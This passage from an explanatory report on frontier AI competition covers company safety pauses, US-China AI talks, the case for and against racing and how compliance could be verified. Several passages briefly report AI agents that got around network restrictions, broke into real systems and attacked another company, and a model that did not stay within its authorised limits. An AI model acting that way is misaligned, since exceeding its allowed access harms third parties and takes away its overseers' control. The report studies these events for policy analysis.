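There are some reasons to suspect that competition contributed to the July incident. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to use less of it. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, it split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model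 risks* (2026). But none of this connects the July incident to a race, and companies also leave gaps in their security when they have no competitors.

### The pauses and the cancelled release

The same company then accepted considerable delays to its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. Many other experiments had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

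A written commitment seems to have contributed to this. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the July attack, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing at that point. The framework itself requires adequate safeguards during development, so training has to wait if they aren't ready. OpenAI met this requirement. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not do so and was still planning the update in its August statement.

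These pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Agence France-Presse reported that the company began releasing Astra to selected organisations on 3 September. That was less than four weeks after OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around its network restrictions. This time it stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India. It set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. It is unclear whether that pause has ended. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported.

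Other companies also paused or delayed work over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had discovered its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, although he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

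In February, Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a safety framework. OpenAI's two-week pause hardly contradicts him, but its broader September pause and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release make his view look too pessimistic. The cancellation is the best counterexample, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after its own tests went badly.

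Most of the other pauses followed a failure that had already affected outsiders. A company in that position risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so it may pause even if it cares only about profit. The pauses therefore show that companies can resist competition once a danger is obvious. They are weaker evidence about whether competition discourages precautions before anything has gone wrong, when monitoring looks like an unnecessary expense.

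These pauses don't seem to have cost any American company its position to a Chinese one, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 slipped down the Artificial Analysis index during the months when most of them took place. OpenAI's Astra shared first place with an Anthropic model on 7 September, but two newer Anthropic models were ahead of it by the end of the month. The pauses may have contributed to Astra's fall, but Anthropic had also paused some of its work, and the top model often changes when a company releases a new one.

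### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, according to Gan. The Associated Press reported that these involve internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

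The audits could still affect how companies respond to each other. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safeguards for the most capable models if it has strong evidence that all those competitors are being careful. Auditors could supply that evidence by sharing their findings. But if they found that a competitor had released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, sharing that finding could help OpenAI justify relaxing its own safeguards. No Chinese company signed the accord, so it provides no information about Chinese safeguards.

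### Competition with China or with each other?

The effect of competition is easiest to trace in the companies' safety rules. OpenAI's clause explicitly concerns other developers, and other developers were one of Anthropic's main reasons for dropping its pledge. But neither company names China or an American rival when it explains these changes. Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", but he declines to name them.

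American competitors probably mattered more than Chinese ones, because they are closer behind Anthropic. Anthropic will delay a dangerous model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a similar one. It would still have OpenAI and Google close behind it if Chinese AI disappeared, but without its American competitors it would lead by about seven months.

The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor. Their appeal to regulators also suggests a domestic problem, because an American law could bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not DeepSeek's work in China. Anthropic was thinking about other countries too, since it calls in its policy for governments to coordinate their rules to prevent a race to the bottom.

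Competition with China seems to have affected American companies' safety commitments mainly through US government policy. Anthropic complained in February that the government had come to favour competitiveness over safety. That complaint did not mention China, but Trump and Bessent both cited competition with China in rejecting a slowdown in September, and American politicians had made similar arguments for years. Fear of China has thus probably helped to prevent a common rule that would let American companies worry less about competition from each other. If they agreed on one, their nearest competitor outside the agreement would be Chinese, and competition with China would affect their safety decisions much more directly.

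## Talks with China and the case against racing

Many supporters of pacing want an agreement with Beijing as well as one among American companies. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither promised to slow down.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic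 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Their officials first discussed it in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Both are senior enough to bargain over chips, but a trade dispute could now interrupt the talks on AI safety. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

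Both governments say they will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the White House's name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about AI far beyond human ability. Before the September meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to agree at most on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

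The incident channel could help after something like the Hugging Face attack. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese data centre on their own, the Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, but only if US officials knew what had happened and Chinese officials believed them. OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing, so US officials might not find out in time to give that warning.

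Bessent described a longer agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement covers much more than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the meeting includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

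Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December.

Much remains unsettled, including who should take part, what to do about open-weight models and whether chip controls are negotiable. The controls may be the hardest issue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres under rules that Bessent's department had helped to draft, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent is therefore in charge of US talks with China about shared risks while also helping to limit China's compute. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The autumn's events suggest this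 is possible for an incident channel, but an agreement to slow down would require far more from both governments.

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China's government wants to lead in AI, but its published plans mostly concern industry and the use of AI, and none has a target for superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong* AI. The word can mean "general-purpose" or "general", so the statement may or may not refer to human-level AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

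Some Chinese executives are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has cited Wu's roadmap and the $53 billion of investment behind it to argue against an American pause. But that sum appears to be the 380 billion yuan Alibaba had already promised for AI and cloud infrastructure, much of which will serve ordinary customers.

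Beijing's treatment of American chips is better evidence than these speeches. In November it was still holding up the Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would rule the world, would probably have let them in. Beijing seems to care more about building its own chip industry, which fits a long contest over technology better than a short race.

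American claims that China is sprinting to build AGI often rest on what China might do later. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that the US set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, but this is not evidence that China has one. The same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so.

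Beijing could change its mind, and foreigners would probably know little about a secret military project. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with American ones, so they can race to build better models even if the Chinese government isn't aiming for superintelligence. But American leaders who treat a Chinese sprint toward superintelligence as a fact are going beyond the public evidence, and an American sprint could help cause a Chinese one.

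### How companies have used the race

American technology companies have invoked China for years when asking for contracts or lighter rules, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

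Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract, and Palantir, which makes military software, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. AI was also becoming much more useful, so the timing doesn't prove that warnings about China produced this money. But Samm Sacks, a China specialist, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

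Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China in calling for stricter chip controls, and Nvidia cited it in asking to sell more chips there. So even someone sure the race is real would have to decide which policy helps to win it.

A self-interested argument can still be true, and Transformer accepts that some people making this one are sincere. The US Air Force stood to gain from the missile gap and was wrong about it, while American chipmakers who stood to gain from protection against Japanese memory chips in the 1980s were right about the threat. Such arguments should therefore be checked against independent evidence. Wang's spending claim is wrong for private investment, where the United States is far ahead. Whether it is right for public spending depends on what counts as AI.

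Opponents of racing have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has close links to Anthropic.

### The case for a decisive lead

Supporters of racing believe that losing would be worse than the risks of the race. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, described the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

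The strongest version of this argument is also about safety. If China will build superintelligence whatever America does, American restraint removes only the American share of the danger. A country with a large lead could stop at the most dangerous moment, test its systems and then continue, but a narrow lead would leave no time for precautions. An authoritarian state that gained a military advantage might keep it permanently, and later generations could then be unable to undo the mistake of letting it get ahead.

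In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain such a lead by developing AI quickly and denying its rivals the chips they need, then offer those rivals a share of the benefits. He feared that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

This case is hard to dismiss if China is committed to building superintelligence, but much weaker if China is still deciding whether to build it. The coalition would ask authoritarian governments to accept democracy or face armies with better AI, which would give Beijing a strong reason to speed up, steal the technology or attack before the coalition is ready. A decisive lead also helps safety only if the leader eventually slows down, which may be hard for a government that has spent years telling voters that winning is everything.

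### Three papers against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing to build superintelligence becomes more dangerous the greater the advantage it would bring. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would give the United States reason to race. But China could then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would also be very hard to control, and it would give whoever commanded it enormous power at home.

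The paper's argument works best against someone who expects AI to bring total victory. But AI could be valuable without being decisive, for example by making a country's cyberattacks much more effective and its factories much more productive. A government might then gain from being ahead without provoking a war or building an AI it can't control. The argument also does not show that racing is worse than letting a determined rival win.

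Katzke and Futerman reply that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether Katzke and Futerman are right depends on what the two governments believe. Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax, and a president who thinks that has little reason to prefer mutual restraint to winning.

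In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. They also think racing would make nuclear war more likely and leave safety researchers too little time. In their view, cooperation could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

Their doubt about domination has some support. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures that protect nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. If he is right, losing a race would be bad for a nuclear power but survivable. That is reassuring for both countries, but it also weakens the warning about war, because a rival has less reason to fear an American lead. The claim about cooperation is harder to defend, because the two governments have so far agreed to exchange information and, by Bessent's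 account, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but not to limit AI development.

The three risks in the title of the "Triple Risk" paper are a rival's victory, a war and a loss of control. The first is the weakest objection to racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees an American win, but the United States has far more compute and would be the favourite. Slowing down would not improve its chances unless China slowed too. American speed also helps China, however, because Chinese developers learn from each new American model.

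Rendall and colleagues' discussion of war is more convincing. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't count AI capabilities the same way, so each side might overestimate its own strength. One side's weapons might already contain undetected malware. A country losing ground might also let a computer decide when to launch nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that better AI could reduce such mistakes by giving leaders more accurate information. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much time leaders have to check the AI's output, and a race would give them less.

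Loss of control is the most important of the three risks because it would harm the winner of the race too. The evidence for this risk is still indirect. OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and attacked another company, but people regained control of them, and nobody knows whether people could regain control of a much more capable system.

### When self-interest leads to a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that two purely selfish states could choose to stop developing superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Dung co-wrote both this paper and the "Triple Risk" paper, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent papers. Two of the preprint's other authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

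In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Their model allows a catastrophe to be much worse than total defeat by a hated rival, while the Armstrong model treats it as no worse. The states' choices also depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure they are of what it takes to build superintelligence.

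In a simplified example, two equally capable states each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, total defeat is worth 0, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it has an 80 percent chance.

If both states pause, each can expect a payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above 1.5, so mutual restraint is stable above that value. But if the rival is already racing, a state can expect 0.425 − 0.15C from racing too and 0.2 − 0.12C from pausing, so pausing is better only if C is above 7.5.

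| Assumptions | Both race | Depends on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, loser gets nothing | C below 1.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | Above 7.5 |
| 15% risk, loser keeps 0.3 | C below 0.75 | 0.75 to 5 | Above 5 |
| 1% risk, loser gets nothing | C below 37 | 37 to 148 | Above 148 |

*A simplified illustration of the reasoning in Roussel and colleagues, with invented values for the chance of winning.*

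In the middle column, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race, so diplomacy could make a difference. Promises to share the benefits of AI could also help, because a smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to reach.

The risk estimate matters even more. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent estimate on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51 percent of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If a government put the risk at 1 percent instead, it would have to see a catastrophe as about 20 times as bad before it paused. Many people would say extinction is more than 148 times as bad as winning is good, but governments seldom reason this way about risks they consider remote.

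Both governments also have to fear a catastrophe. If only the leading state does, it may pause while the trailing state races to overtake it. American opponents of unilateral pacing expect China to respond this way. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level, and that some uncertainty about what superintelligence requires makes a pause more likely.

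They think people increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious harm, and cite open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The letters and poll are better evidence of what scientists and voters think than of what Trump and Xi think. Xi did tell Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but a leader can say that without committing to anything. Trump said the same week that he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

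### Deterrence by sabotage

Two states that don't trust each other might still restrain themselves out of fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying on a project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply and finally the data centre. The paper recommends that governments make these threats clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

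Wang's position has changed with his audience. Two months before the paper appeared, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang, now the head of AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that he could hardly imagine humans controlling something a thousand times smarter than themselves. The paper does allow for competition, since it opposes a bid for total dominance but not an ordinary lead.

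Critics, including several RAND researchers, doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. Nobody knows when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and a state that waits for certainty may act too late. An early strike could start a war over a project that was years from success or would never have worked.

Sabotage might also achieve very little. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places, and researchers would still have their knowledge after a data centre was bombed. The United States has more companies and data centres than China, so China would find it harder to stop an American project than the United States would to stop a Chinese one. The threat of sabotage would also give each side a reason to hide its training runs or move them underground.

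Even an imperfect threat can make a leader hesitate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing. Deterrence seems most useful as a backup to an agreement, when both sides know what is forbidden and have some way to detect it. Without an agreement, each government would have to guess what its rival was building and how much the rival would tolerate.

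### What each side could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor. A handful of companies make the advanced processors and their memory, so inspectors could record each new chip and later check that it was still in its declared location. Satellite images can show large data centres, their cooling equipment and their power lines. But the records would not include smuggled chips or chips made before the agreement began, and Americans would find it hard to count Huawei's chips without access to SMIC's factories.

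Larger training runs are easier to find. An H200 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run at the House bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a month. The chips would need around 15 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre, so they could easily be missed in satellite images. A run 100 times larger, probably closer to the size of today's largest, would take 100,000 chips more than nine months and draw about 150 megawatts. An agreement that covered only the largest runs would therefore be much easier to enforce than the limit in the House bill.

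Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model's weights during training. The developer would log the whole run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to check that the results matched the records. This could reveal a forbidden training run without anyone watching the data centre continuously. But inspectors would have to handle some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and no two rival governments have tried such a system on frontier models.

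A limit on AI research would be harder to verify than a limit on training, because chips do much the same work whether an AI model is writing code for a customer or for its own successor. Inspectors might need to read the conversations to tell the two apart. They would also struggle to detect better algorithms, stolen weights or a model that had learned from a rival's answers, all of which can improve a country's AI without new chips. The understanding on military decisions has a similar weakness, because a software update could remove human control from a weapon without changing how it looks.

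An agreement only has to catch large violations before they produce a dangerous system or a decisive advantage. Chip records, inspections and protection for people who report violations might make that possible for training runs that take most of a year. It would be much harder if new methods let a small data centre do the same work in weeks.

Getting both governments to trust the monitoring equipment could be as hard as developing it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. An inspector would want similar functions. China is unlikely to accept them in a chip designed in California unless its own engineers can examine them, and Washington would want the same access to Huawei's chips.
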